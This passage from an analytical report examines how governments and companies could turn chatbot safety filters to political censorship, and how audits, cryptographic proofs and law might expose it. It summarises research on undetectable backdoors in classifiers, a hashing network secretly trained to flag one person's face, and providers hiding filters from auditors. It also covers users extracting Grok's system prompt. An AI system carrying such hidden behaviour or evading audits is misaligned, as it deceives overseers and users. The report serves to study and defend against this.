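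Court orders have more legal force than India's advisory, but these applied to published answers and did not change the model. A user who asked Grok the same question the next day could have received the same reply. Faruk Çayır, a lawyer quoted by the Stockholm Center for Freedom, warned that officials might go further and try to stop AI systems from responding to particular subjects. That would require changing the model or its filters, and no such order is known so far.

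### Missouri's letters about Donald Trump

In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft about a test question asking chatbots to rank the last five US presidents on antisemitism. The Jerusalem Post reported that Bailey objected to the chatbots ranking Donald Trump last and called their answers "censorship".

In the letters, Bailey demanded information, including whether the companies had trained their chatbots to distort historical facts. He claimed authority under laws against fraud and false advertising, according to the Missouri Attorney General's Office. He did not order any changes, so the pressure on the companies came from the threat of a lawsuit.

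A ranking of presidents is an opinion, and one unwelcome ranking is poor evidence that a company deceived its customers. Bailey's supporters could say that a company deceives customers if it advertises neutral answers and trains its chatbot to disparage one politician. Reason, a libertarian magazine, described the investigation as punishment for failing to spread pro-Trump propaganda. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* contrasts Bailey's letters, which in effect sought more censorship, with an inquiry by Jim Jordan, a Republican congressman. Jordan suspected the Biden administration of pressing technology companies to censor their AI products, and sought records from 16 of them.

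No chatbot is publicly known to have changed as a result of the letters. The easiest response would have been to have chatbots stop ranking politicians, which would have looked to users like any other cautious refusal.

### US purchasing rules

The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an order Trump signed on 23 July 2025, allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires accurate answers that admit uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", forbids developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A company can meet the requirement to be open about such judgements by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or test results.

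The order binds agencies and does not regulate the chatbots that companies provide to other customers. It affects companies through their contracts with agencies. If a company fails to fix a violation within a reasonable time, the agency can cancel the contract and charge the company for removing the system.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises federal agencies, issued the detailed guidance that December. The guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), requires sellers to supply basic documents, such as their rules on acceptable use, and a way for users to complain about biased answers. Agencies may also ask which kinds of output a company's safety filters restrict, what the company changed to comply with a foreign government's rules, and which classifiers a reseller added. Someone looking for a retargeted harm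 detector would ask much the same questions. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the government's purchasing, then spent most of 2026 drafting a standard contract clause. The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), provided that an AI system "must not refuse" to produce output because of the seller's discretionary policies, but did not require the seller to retrain the model. A company can switch off a harm detector that runs separately from the model without retraining anything, so an agency could have demanded answers that the detector blocked for everyone else.

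GSA removed that rule in June after objections from industry, but made the neutrality duty stricter. The March draft had asked for "commercial efforts" to comply with the two principles, while the June draft required contractors to ensure that their models complied. The new draft also named training data, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and system prompts as ways a company might introduce bias. In a client note, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) advised contractors to discuss built-in moderation with their AI suppliers and to record cases in which models declined relevant questions. The lawyers evidently saw ordinary safety filters as a possible breach of the neutrality rule.

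Companies protested again. An industry coalition told GSA that contractors who only resell or host a model cannot guarantee its neutrality, and the software company Palantir asked the agency to withdraw the proposal (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

The final clause is much milder. It drops the ban on embedding partisan judgements and requires sellers only to make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively. But the government may still run automated tests for "unsolicited ideological content" and may suspend a model at any time, according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Companies must tell the government within seven days about changes that materially increase bias or weaken safety guardrails. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, according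 to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a note from the law firm Wiley. Formal rulemaking is still to come.

### Protection against bias or pressure on opinion

The government presents these rules as protection against bias that developers have hidden in their models, and this argument has some merit. One of the order's examples is an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings because, the White House says, its developer had put diversity ahead of accuracy. Users had not asked for the change and could not see the reason for it. A buyer can reasonably refuse a product that does this, and the disclosure rules would also help expose bias in the government's favour.

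Critics see pressure on companies to adopt the administration's views. The order calls diversity, equity and inclusion "pervasive and destructive" and includes unconscious bias and systemic racism among its associated concepts. It gives no example of bias from the political right. An official who had read the order might consider a model ideological for accurately summarising research on unconscious bias or systemic racism. Ball and Hackemann treat the administration's demands as an attempt to make models conform to its agenda, though they do not trace a particular change in a model to this order.

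The written rules have become more neutral, though not steadily. OMB left diversity out when it restated the second principle, GSA's March draft restored it as an example of ideological dogma, and the June draft removed it again. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) observed that OMB's guidance resembled how the government treats high-risk contracts, and that "woke" appeared only in the order's title. These changes make the current rules easier to defend than the order that led to them.

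The tests are now the greater danger. The final clause does not define "unsolicited ideological content", and a company that cannot see how officials measure it has reason to make its model avoid anything that might count. The March draft did not require GSA to reveal its tests, and the June draft required disclosure only when the government used a result against a contractor. A government that wanted only to expose hidden bias could publish the questions after each round of testing, so that outsiders could check whether left-wing and right-wing slants received the same score.

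Enforcement may also be too weak to change much. In March, Hickok (2026) criticised OMB's guidance for letting sellers evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

### Grok's changed instructions

Governments had to write to companies, sue them or threaten to cancel their contracts, but an owner can change the product directly. Ball and Hackemann report that Musk publicly promised to "fix" Grok's answers on subjects such as birth rates, left-wing violence and non-binary genders, and that the chatbot's tone soon shifted. They trace the changes to the system prompt.

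In February 2025, users got Grok to reveal its system prompt and found an instruction that came close to censorship. It told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had acted without approval, and the company removed the instruction.

In May, Grok began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. Ball and Hackemann describe this as a deliberate effort to promote Musk's politics. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation, and began publishing its prompts. Outsiders cannot determine who ordered the change, but on either account a few lines of text were enough to alter what Grok told the public about politics.

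Reports disagree about what changed that July, when Grok praised Hitler and insulted Erdoğan. According to bianet, xAI had temporarily altered Grok's content filters to lift restrictions on politically sensitive topics, and later reversed this. If that is literally true, xAI had a political filter before any Turkish court became involved. But Ball and Hackemann attribute Grok's behaviour in the same period to an instruction to be more "politically incorrect", so bianet may have used "filters" loosely to mean the prompt. The Turkish order probably doesn't explain the reversal, because Grok's praise of Hitler had already given xAI a reason to act in every country. xAI also said it had moved to block hate speech before Grok posted it, which is an ordinary use of a harm detector.

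### When a flag reaches the police

Governments can also press companies to change what they do when a detector flags something, including whether they tell the police. US law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material that they find. It doesn't require them to report violence, but they may give the police a user's messages if they believe in good faith that somebody is in danger of death or serious injury.

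In August 2025 OpenAI said that its systems pick out conversations in which a user seems to be planning to harm others, and that trained staff read them. The staff may refer a case to the police if they find an imminent threat of serious physical harm. OpenAI said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

In 2026, after the Canadian mass shooting, OpenAI loosened this standard by no longer requiring a known target, means or time. These details help distinguish a plan from an outburst. A furious message saying someone should shoot the finance minister gives no weapon or date, but a reviewer afraid of missing the next attack may now be more inclined to pass it on.

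There appears to be no documented case of a chatbot provider outside China reporting a user to the police for a political opinion. Such a case could easily stay hidden, since the police need not tell people what prompted a visit. In China, the 2023 measures require providers to report illegal use, and some political speech is illegal.

The Canadian case is the clearest example outside China of a government influencing what a company does with its detector's flags. The detector already screened for violence and the police already received some referrals, so the change expanded an existing procedure within its stated purpose.

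### How many cases involved a retargeted detector

The political cases divide into demands to suppress answers, demands to stop suppressing or slanting them, and changes a company made on its own.

| Case | Kind | Legal force | Known change to the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, 2024 | Demand to suppress | Advisory threatening penalties, softened after two weeks | Google addressed the Modi answer by unknown means |
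| Turkey, 2025–2026 | Demand to suppress | Court orders | None to the model; X removed or hid posts |
| Missouri, 2025 | In effect a demand to suppress, presented as a complaint about bias | Demand for information, backed by the threat of a lawsuit | None known |
| US purchasing rules, 2025–2026 | Demand to stop suppressing or slanting | Contract terms | None known |
| Grok, 2025 | Company's own changes | None needed | System prompt |

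None of the five cases documents anyone retargeting a harm detector. One worked through written instructions, and another through the removal or blocking of published answers. In the other three, either nothing is known to have changed or the company did not explain how it made the change. No documented change came from retraining a model, and no government made a company withdraw its chatbot, though Turkey threatened a ban.

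Russia and Vietnam are missing from the table because there is too little evidence. Ball and Hackemann, drawing on a report by Freedom House, include both among countries where governments have reportedly intervened in AI models or tried to develop ones that follow their politics. They do not identify a particular rule, a company's response or a technical change. Noels and colleagues found that Russian models refused most often in Russian and about people born in Russia, which is consistent with state pressure but doesn't show that the state ordered the refusals. One of those models, GigaChat, comes from Sberbank, a majority state-owned bank, where officials could make their wishes known without publishing anything.

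The count of zero probably understates how often companies adjust detectors for political reasons. Courts publish some of their orders, and users can sometimes trick a chatbot into reciting its system prompt. Outsiders have no similar way to detect a changed threshold or a relabelled training set, and the public learned of Meta's lowered thresholds in 2023 only through internal documents. Still, the cases suggest that people who want a quick change in what a chatbot says about politics have easier methods, since a court can block a post within a day and an owner can rewrite a prompt in minutes.

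## Whether an audit can find a hidden political filter

Anyone who suspects a hidden political filter has to test the chatbot from outside, examine the detector itself, or persuade the provider to prove what it is running.

### Matched requests from outside

In a black-box test, an auditor sees only a system's inputs and outputs. To look for a political filter, the auditor can send pairs of requests that differ only in their target, such as requests for a satirical poem about each of two presidents, and compare the refusal rates.

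The number of requests needed depends on the size of the gap. Suppose the true refusal rates are 14% and 34%, the averages the Oversight Board found for permissive and restrictive countries. The auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap (80% power) and accepts a 5% chance of reporting a gap where none exists. Each group then needs roughly this many prompts:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)²

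Here *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the two refusal rates, and 7.85 comes from the two error limits. The formula gives 68, and a slightly more careful version gives 71, so about 70 prompts per group are enough. Smaller gaps take many more prompts to detect, with about 860 per group needed to separate 14% from 19%.

The 70 prompts have to be independent. Seven requests in ten wordings each also make 70 prompts, but a chatbot that refuses one wording will often refuse the others. If the correlation between wordings is 0.5, the auditor learns only as much from the 70 prompts as from 13 independent ones. An auditor who compares 40 countries with a baseline, each at the 5% level, should also expect about two false alarms from a perfectly fair chatbot. A stricter level prevents most of them but roughly doubles the number of prompts needed per country.

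Even a clear gap in refusals doesn't reveal whether a detector caused it, and counting refusals misses slanted answers altogether.

### Finding a rare rule

A filter aimed at one protest would barely affect average refusal rates. Suppose a hidden rule fires on a fraction *p* of the auditor's prompts. The chance that *n* prompts all miss it is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. To have a 95% chance of triggering the rule at least once, the auditor needs about 300 prompts if it fires on 1 in 100, and about 30,000 if it fires on 1 in 10,000.

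Those 30,000 prompts would trigger the rule only three times on average. A detector that wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless messages would also block about 15 others, so the auditor would have to notice that three of the roughly 18 blocked messages concern the same protest. Sending ten variations of each blocked message would help show whether its subject or its wording caused the block.

An auditor who tests the right subject needs far fewer prompts. If the rule catches 90% of messages about the protest, two differently worded prompts about it have a 99% chance of triggering at least one block, provided the detector's misses are independent. An auditor could try 500 subjects with four prompts each, 2,000 prompts in all, and would almost certainly find the rule if the protest was among them. If it wasn't, the auditor would probably still miss the rule after a million more prompts on the same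 subjects.

An auditor with a limited budget should therefore spend it first on people who know what a government currently wants to hide. The auditor can also find subjects to test in court orders, leaked keyword lists and recently deleted posts. The list of subjects needs to be updated often, because an audit can't include slogans that protesters invent after it is done.

The provider may also treat the auditor differently from other users. It could recognize a test from thousands of nearly identical political requests sent by a new account, or it could apply the filter only in one province. Spreading the prompts across ordinary accounts in the affected area would reduce both problems, but it could endanger the account holders in a repressive country.

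### What an auditor can see from inside

An auditor with inside access can read the detector's policy, training labels, thresholds and change log, and can run the detector on a set of political messages. Each kind of access is more useful for finding some hidden changes than others.

| Hidden change | Black-box test | Inside access |
|---|---|---|
| A new rule against discussing one protest | Finds it if the auditor tries that protest | The rule appears in the written policy |
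| Training labels that treat strike calls as incitement | Can find extra refusals but not their cause | The labels show it if the auditor checks that subject |
| A lower threshold for one region | Can find it from accounts in that region | The settings and change log show it |
| Copies of flagged messages sent to the police | Cannot see it | The auditor must trace what happens after a flag |
| A second filter missing from the provider's records | Can find its effects | The auditor may miss it entirely |

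Knowing which subject to look for also helps auditors inside the company. Suppose 200 of 100,000 training examples are calls to strike that annotators wrongly marked as incitement. An auditor reading examples at random would need to read about 1,500 to have a 95% chance of finding one. Searching for the word "strike" would find most of them in minutes.

A detector's scores can also reveal a bias that hasn't yet blocked anything. If the threshold is 0.5 and a flyer scores 0.45 when it attacks one president but 0.05 when it attacks another, a black-box test records two passes. The scores show that lowering the threshold slightly would block only the first version.

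But the auditor examines only what the provider hands over. The provider could supply an older version of the detector, leave a second detector off its inventory, or delete entries from the change log. If the operator sends the filter's settings with each message, as OpenGuardrails allows, the model's files will not contain any political setting. A rise in flags might reveal the filter, but a narrow rule may add too few to notice.

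A provider can also pass off targeted refusals as caution. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) examines classifiers that give no decision when their confidence is low. In its example, a lender sends "uncertain" loan applicants into a slow review instead of openly rejecting them. The paper introduces Mirage, a training method that lowers a classifier's confidence about a chosen group but keeps its top prediction correct.

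For instance, Mirage might train a two-answer classifier to give the right answer a probability of only 60% for members of the group. If the lender sends anyone whose result has a confidence below 70% to the slow review, everyone in the group ends up there. An auditor who checks only whether the classifier's best guesses are correct will find nothing wrong.

The trick can be detected because the classifier is right far more often than its stated confidence implies. Rabanser and colleagues therefore compare confidence with accuracy on an auditor's test set. They use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing anything else, to show that the confidence figures came from the provider's model while keeping the model secret. In their experiments the comparison exposed the manipulation, but the test set has to include the targeted group. If a provider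 made its detector "unsure" about opposition slogans, an audit whose test set had no such slogans would miss it.

### A hidden face in an image matcher

Perceptual hashing converts an image into a string of numbers that stays nearly the same when somebody crops or recolours the image. Apple planned to scan photos with this technique but abandoned the plan. Modern versions use a neural network for the conversion. In *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose*, Jain, Creţu and colleagues (2023) tested whether the network's supplier could secretly train it to recognise one person's face.

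The researchers trained their networks on a million ordinary images to give similar numbers to edited copies of an image and different numbers to different images. They also included photographs of faces. All 100 training photos of the target person had the same label, so the network learned to group them together. Every other face photo had its own label, even when two showed the same person, so the network did not learn to recognise people in general.

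Jain and colleagues trained ten such networks, each with a different target, and ten ordinary ones for comparison.

| Median result | Ordinary networks | Networks with a hidden target |
|---|---|---|
| Edited copies found | 49.5% | 49.3% |
| Copy matches that were correct | 90.2% | 90.7% |
| New photos of the target found | 1.2% | 67.2% |
| New photos of other people found | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Images wrongly flagged by the full system, per million | 2,873 | 2,774 |

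The hidden function therefore had almost no effect on the network's official task. Its reliability varied a good deal between targets and was much lower with fewer than 50 training photos. A single network could also search for all ten people, but it then found only 51% of their new photos.

The scheme also needs an entry in the database of illegal images that matches the target's face. Adding the target's own photos would expose the scheme, so the researchers altered an unrelated image until its numbers matched the average for the target's photos. They used pictures of dogs in place of illegal images, and the altered pictures looked almost the same as the originals. One altered image was enough for the full effect, so a person checking the database by eye would see only another illegal picture.

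Jain and colleagues argue that even an auditor with both the network and the database would probably suspect nothing. Part of their evidence is that the network's internal activations looked similar for images with and without faces, which is a fairly weak test. They don't claim that the function is impossible to find. An auditor who tested three photos of the target would have about a 96% chance of at least one match, assuming the median rate and independent results, but it is hard to know whose photos to test.

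The experiment involved images, so it doesn't show that a harm detector for text could hide a political rule as well. But the training method would be easy to copy. A provider could label one slogan as harmful and include many other political messages among the harmless examples. The detector might then pass a general political test and still flag the slogan.

### Behaviour that no auditor can feasibly find

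In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor in a classifier so well that finding it is computationally infeasible. The backdoor lets anyone with a secret key flip the classifier's decision by slightly changing the input. In their example, a company trains a loan classifier for a bank and then sells applicants tiny changes to their forms that guarantee approval.

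The first method works on any classifier and relies on digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Roughly, the altered classifier checks each input for a hidden valid signature. If it finds one, it gives the answer the key's holder wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. An auditor who can only send inputs would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two classifiers differ. The theorem assumes that forging signatures is infeasible, and it doesn't cover an auditor who can read the classifier's code.

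The second result is stronger but applies to fewer models. The dishonest trainer uses the agreed algorithm and data, and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. Even an auditor who has the complete network and its training data cannot detect this. Goldwasser and colleagues proved the result for two simple kinds of model, Random Fourier Features and networks with a single hidden layer. The proofs assume that there is no efficient way to solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, or to find a tightly connected group hidden in a random network. The paper leaves open whether a trainer could do the same with other popular methods, such as those that produce language models.

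Neither theorem describes an ordinary political filter. The backdoors they rely on stay hidden because the inputs that trigger them almost never occur in normal data. A censor wants to catch messages from people who know no secret trigger, and anyone who types the banned slogan can see that it is blocked.

The theorems are more relevant to selective treatment. For example, an app could add an invisible trigger to messages from listed dissidents, so that the detector blocked them but allowed the same words from everyone else. An auditor testing the detector alone would find nothing. The auditor would need to examine the app, whose code must contain or fetch the list of names.

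Goldwasser and colleagues also considered ways to disable a backdoor without finding it. Further training may not help, because the signature-based backdoors can survive it. Adding random noise to each input can work, but only if the defender knows roughly how large a change the trigger makes. A trainer could also prove that it ran the agreed algorithm with honestly chosen random numbers. Such a proof would suit a customer who only rents computing power, but it's much harder to use when the provider also designs the training.

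### Proving what is on a secret list

A provider can publish proofs that anyone can check, instead of leaving an audit to search for what it may be hiding. Boston University's *The Broken Promise of Apple's Announced Forbidden-photo Reporting System* (2021) criticised Apple's plan for giving the public no way to verify what the phones would be looking for. *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2023) presents three protocols designed to address this without publishing the list of hashes.

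The first protocol proves to the public that named outside groups, such as child-safety organisations in different countries, have approved the list. This resembles Apple's two-source rule, except that anyone can check it.

The second protocol can prove that a particular lawful image, such as a famous protest photograph, is not on the list, without revealing the list's contents.

The third protocol eventually notifies users if the system wrongly matches their harmless photos, so the service can't keep such mistakes secret indefinitely.

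A zero-knowledge set, a general cryptographic tool described in *zkSBOM* (2026), lets the owner of a secret list prove that an item is not on it. The owner first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the list's contents without revealing them. When somebody asks about an item, the owner produces a proof that it is or isn't on the list, and anyone can check the proof against the code. The proof reveals nothing about the other items, not even how many there are. An owner who secretly changed the list could no longer produce proofs that fit the old code.

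Scheffler and colleagues accept that technology alone can't fully settle whether people should trust the list or the software that uses it. The altered dog pictures illustrate both problems. Groups that approve images by eye would approve an altered illegal image, and a proof could correctly show that the target's own photo is not on the list even though the phone would still treat that photo as a match.

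### From a list to a classifier

Outside groups can inspect every entry on a hash list, but they can't inspect every message a classifier might flag.

Part of the method for auditing hash lists also works for AI detectors. A provider could publish a cryptographic commitment to its detector's weights, policy and threshold, and outside groups could sign it after an inspection. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (2025) proposes that publishers sign their models and that trainers commit to their training data, so that trainers can later prove whether it included a particular item. A provider could then prove that it had not trained its detector on a certain opposition leaflet. But this would prove less than showing that a hash list excludes the leaflet, because a classifier trained on similar leaflets may still flag it.

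Proofs about the detector's output would be more useful. Zero-knowledge proofs like those Rabanser and colleagues used can show that a committed model gave a particular answer to a particular input. Campaigners could submit 1,000 political messages and ask for proof that the detector passes all of them. If they drew the messages at random from a larger collection and all 1,000 passed, they could be 95% confident that the detector blocks less than about 0.3% of that collection. This is the 3/*p* rule in reverse, and it has the same weakness, which is that the result doesn't cover subjects missing from the collection.

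Notifying users of mistakes would be the easiest part to copy, since a chatbot can tell people when a filter has blocked them. But someone would still have to decide which blocks were mistakes, which is much harder for a political flyer than for a holiday photo.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a proof that a model's further training used only examples that a declared policy allows. The proof would expose a provider that added forbidden examples or skipped steps. But if annotators had already mislabelled calls to strike in the approved data, the proof could be valid and the detector would still be biased.

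The main obstacle to proofs of training has been the computation they require. In 2025 Rabanser and colleagues considered them infeasible except for simple models. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) tries to make them efficient enough for large language models, and includes a proof that secret weights achieve a stated result on public text. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) warns of gaps between the assumptions behind cryptographic certification and the way people use it.

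### Proving which filter is running

A provider could have its detector inspected and certified, then run a different one. Related research looks for companies that sell access to one language model but secretly answer with a cheaper one. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) compares a service's answers with those of a trusted copy and tries to estimate what share of requests another model handled. *API-TAIL* (2026) identifies small shares as the hard case, because most answers still come from the advertised model. A filter against one protest would affect a very small share of requests.

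Such tests can also wrongly accuse honest services. *API-TAIL* allows a false-alarm rate of up to 10% for each honest service. If 20 of 1,000 services were cheating and a test with the maximum rate caught all of them, it would also accuse about 98 honest ones, so only about one accusation in six would be correct. According to *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026), methods that rely only on a model's output are often easy to defeat, while many alternatives need internal access or an honest provider.

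Another approach uses a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer's hardware that can sign a statement about exactly which program it ran. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) used one to prove that an answer had passed through a particular published filter.

The operator loads a public program containing the filter, and the hardware computes a fingerprint of the program's code. The operator then adds its own AI agent, which stays private. For each answer, the hardware signs a statement containing the program's fingerprint and another computed from the user's message and the answer. The user can compute both fingerprints independently and check the signature.

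Jin and colleagues simulated operators who changed the filter's code, the signed statement or the answer, and the check caught every attempt. The protected environment made answers and filtering about 34% slower on average. The computer cost $0.192 an hour instead of about $0.01, because the whole filtering program had to fit in protected memory. Users had to trust Amazon, which ran the hardware. They also had to trust an outside service, because the filter in these tests was a guard model that the program called over the internet.

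Jin and colleagues warn that such a proof does not guarantee safety. Their guard model caught only 54% of the unsafe content in the test, and a dishonest operator can look for ways around a filter whose code is public.

For political censorship, the larger problem is that the proof shows only that the published filter ran. The operator's agent remains secret and could have hidden instructions to avoid the protest. The system therefore protects users from an operator who skips a filter, but not from a censor who adds one.

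*KNOX* (2026) uses similar hardware to sign a policy together with its source material, including the user's request and the applicable regulations, so that nobody can later substitute a more permissive policy. The signature should also expose a stricter substitute. But to rule out a hidden political filter, the signed record would have to cover everything between the user's message and the final answer, including the system prompt, the blocklists and any settings sent with the message. A signature only proves which rules ran, so outsiders would also need to read those rules or trust someone who had.

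## Rules that would keep safety filtering apart from political control

Audits and cryptographic proofs can expose a political filter only if someone makes the provider submit to them. Lawmakers, courts, companies and researchers have tried or proposed six kinds of safeguard, and how well each works depends on who wants the censorship.

Most political misuse of safety filters would fall into one of three cases. An operator may act without the provider's knowledge, as when a tax office sets its chatbot's filter to block complaints about ministers. A provider may willingly slant its own detector to suit its owner or to please a government that has made no threats. Or a state may compel the provider and also control the courts that could overrule the order.

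### Confining detectors to named hazards

A purpose limit is a closed list of the hazards that detectors may cover. It defines each hazard narrowly and requires an outside body's approval before anyone adds another. For example, a definition tied to the chemicals listed in the Chemical Weapons Convention would be hard to apply to political satire.

EU law already limits some filters this way. The temporary exception that lets companies scan private messages covers only child sexual abuse. Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation forbids companies to reuse personal data, including any in filter logs, for a purpose incompatible with the original one. But under Article 6(4), a government can allow such reuse by passing a law that is a necessary and proportionate measure for an aim such as national security.

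The long record of child-abuse hash lists is the best evidence that purpose limits can hold. No chatbot seems to have a comparable record.

A closed list of categories fails if one entry is vague, like the catch-all item in China's standard. It also does not cover changes to settings. In October 2023, Meta lowered its thresholds for Palestinian comments without adding a category, so a useful limit would also have to cover thresholds and regional differences.

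Operators need some freedom to add restrictions. A bank, for example, has good reason to keep its help-desk bot from discussing politics. A provider could allow this restriction if the bot tells users the subject is off limits, but could refuse it to public bodies that answer questions about their own conduct.

Critics of purpose limits can fairly object that waiting for approval would delay responses to new harms. The delay would be limited, because much of what changes from week to week is the wording of attacks. A provider that retrains its chemical-weapons filter against a new jailbreak needs no approval, because the filter still covers the same hazard. For a new hazard, the provider could switch a detector on at once, announce it, and switch it off after 30 days unless the outside body agreed. The expiry date matters, since Meta's crisis thresholds were still in place two months later.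 A harder problem is that providers who want to avoid seeking approval would have a reason to define their original categories broadly.

A rule that limits a filter to safety uses can stop an operator from using it for political censorship if the provider enforces the rule. It can also stop a provider that is willing to censor if the approving body is independent. It does little when the state decides what to block, as Russia's blacklist showed.

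### Publishing rules and flag rates

Ball and Hackemann want providers to release their alignment policies, methods and data, at least to independent auditors. They suggest that a certificate of such disclosure could help a company compete. Some providers already publish some of this information. Anthropic explained its August 2026 change to the biology filter, and xAI began posting Grok's system prompts in May 2025.

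Grok also shows the limits of publishing prompts. In July 2025, outsiders could find the instruction about "politically incorrect" claims in the prompts xAI had posted, which helped explain the chatbot's behaviour, but having to publish the instruction had not stopped xAI from writing it.

Flag rates help only if the provider breaks them down, for example by province. In the earlier invented example, a ban on discussing one protest added only 180 flags to the day's usual 590. Suppose all the protest messages came from a province with 2% of the traffic. Its daily flags would rise from about 12 to about 192, a sixteenfold jump that would be easy to notice. The police could also use these figures to see where people were discussing the protest. Publishing them after a delay, or giving them only to an auditor, would reduce that danger.

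One objection to publishing the rules is that people who seek weapons can read them too. This objection is strong for technical detail, because an attacker who sees a list of the chemical names that trigger a block learns which names to disguise. It is weak for general headings. Sharma and colleagues published "purifying restricted chemicals" as an example of forbidden content, and nobody could learn how to do it from that phrase. The objection has almost no force for political rules, since a ban on insulting presidents contains nothing that would help someone make a weapon.

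A provider could publish the headings of its filtering rules, a dated log of changes, and the full text of every rule that touches political speech, while showing thresholds and chemical details only to auditors. The public would still have to rely on the auditors to confirm that the withheld part contains only chemistry.

Publishing filter settings would expose an operator that adds political rules without the provider's involvement, if the operator's settings were published along with the provider's. A provider that censors willingly would face more risk, because it would have to either reveal the political rule or falsify the record, and employees may leak the falsification. A state that forces a provider to censor can also order it to leave the political rule out of the published record.

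### Telling users about government requests

The Oversight Board recommends that AI companies disclose government requests that affect a model's output and explain how they responded. Its proposal covers training, fine-tuning, review before launch and regular reporting afterwards. Companies would also publish their policy for handling demands that conflict with international human rights law.

The Board modelled this on what social media and search companies already do. Google has published counts of government removal requests since 2010, and other large platforms followed. Records of individual removals have helped outsiders such as Yadav and colleagues, who based many of their test prompts on them.

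These reports mostly count formal requests, such as court orders, but much pressure is informal, such as emails and phone calls to a company's staff. Louisiana and Missouri sued the Biden administration in 2022 over its contacts with social media companies. The case uncovered more than 20,000 pages of documents, according to *Victory for free speech in Louisiana!* from the Louisiana Attorney General's Office. The Board asks companies to tell users about informal pressure too, but a company would have to decide whether a minister's angry remark counts.

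Requests to chatbot providers are also harder to itemise. A platform can list each post it has hidden, but a government might ask a chatbot provider to lower a detector's threshold or add training examples, which would affect future answers.

The Board's other main proposal is a clear notice whenever law, company policy or government pressure has led to a refusal or influenced an answer. The notice would name the country and the restriction. Qwen's warning about "inappropriate content" is far too vague to meet this standard.

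The notice should come from the component that blocked the answer, because a model's own explanation of a refusal is unreliable. A separate detector can record a reason for each block. A model trained on censored text has no such record, and its provider may not know that it is repeating a censor's account. To address this, the Board recommends human rights checks at every stage of development. It also recommends that providers describe their safety measures to business and government customers in standard documents, so that these customers don't unknowingly pass on a restriction.

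The law can forbid companies from disclosing government orders. In early 2025 the British government reportedly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups, under a statute that bars companies from revealing such orders. Apple withdrew the feature in Britain, so users could tell that something had happened but not what. Some companies publish a "warrant canary", a regular statement that they have received no secret order, and stop publishing it when they receive one. A state that controls the courts can punish a company for stopping.

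Notices would help users of an operator's chatbot, provided the operator cannot turn them off. A provider that willingly follows a friendly official's suggestion may not disclose it, and one that is compelled to comply may have to keep quiet.

### What US courts allow officials to demand

Two US Supreme Court cases from 2024 established that officials may not coerce companies into suppressing speech, and that the people affected may be unable to challenge such coercion in court.

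In *NRA v. Vullo*, decided on 30 May, the National Rifle Association alleged that New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had threatened insurers and banks with enforcement to make them drop the group because of its views on guns. All nine justices agreed that this, if true, would violate the First Amendment. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, summarised the principle as a ban on censoring "by private coercion". The principle doesn't depend on the kind of company, so it should also protect a chatbot provider whose regulator threatens penalties unless a filter blocks criticism of the governor.

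Officials may still try to persuade companies. To tell persuasion from coercion, courts consider the official's tone and powers, whether the official mentioned consequences, and whether the company took the message as a threat. Even when a threat is clear, the injured party may get no compensation. In 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from the NRA's claim because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

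Louisiana, Missouri and five social media users brought *Murthy v. Missouri*. On 26 June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the plaintiffs had no standing, or legal right, to seek an injunction (SCOTUSblog, *Murthy v. Missouri*), so it didn't decide whether the government's pressure on platforms was unlawful. Justice Amy Coney Barrett observed that the platforms had long acted against speech they considered false or misleading (First Amendment Encyclopedia, *Murthy v. Missouri (2024)*). That made it hard for a user whose post disappeared to show that the government was the cause.

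A chatbot user would find this even harder to show, because the provider's harm detector was already in use and making mistakes before any official contacted the provider. The user would also have to show that the government was likely to cause further refusals. Sperry (2024), in *What Does Murthy v Missouri Mean for Online Speech?*, concluded that such pressure may be impossible to challenge in practice unless the companies themselves sue, which a willing provider has no reason to do. Disclosing government requests would help, because a record showing that refusals began the week after an official's letter is the kind of evidence the *Murthy* plaintiffs lacked.

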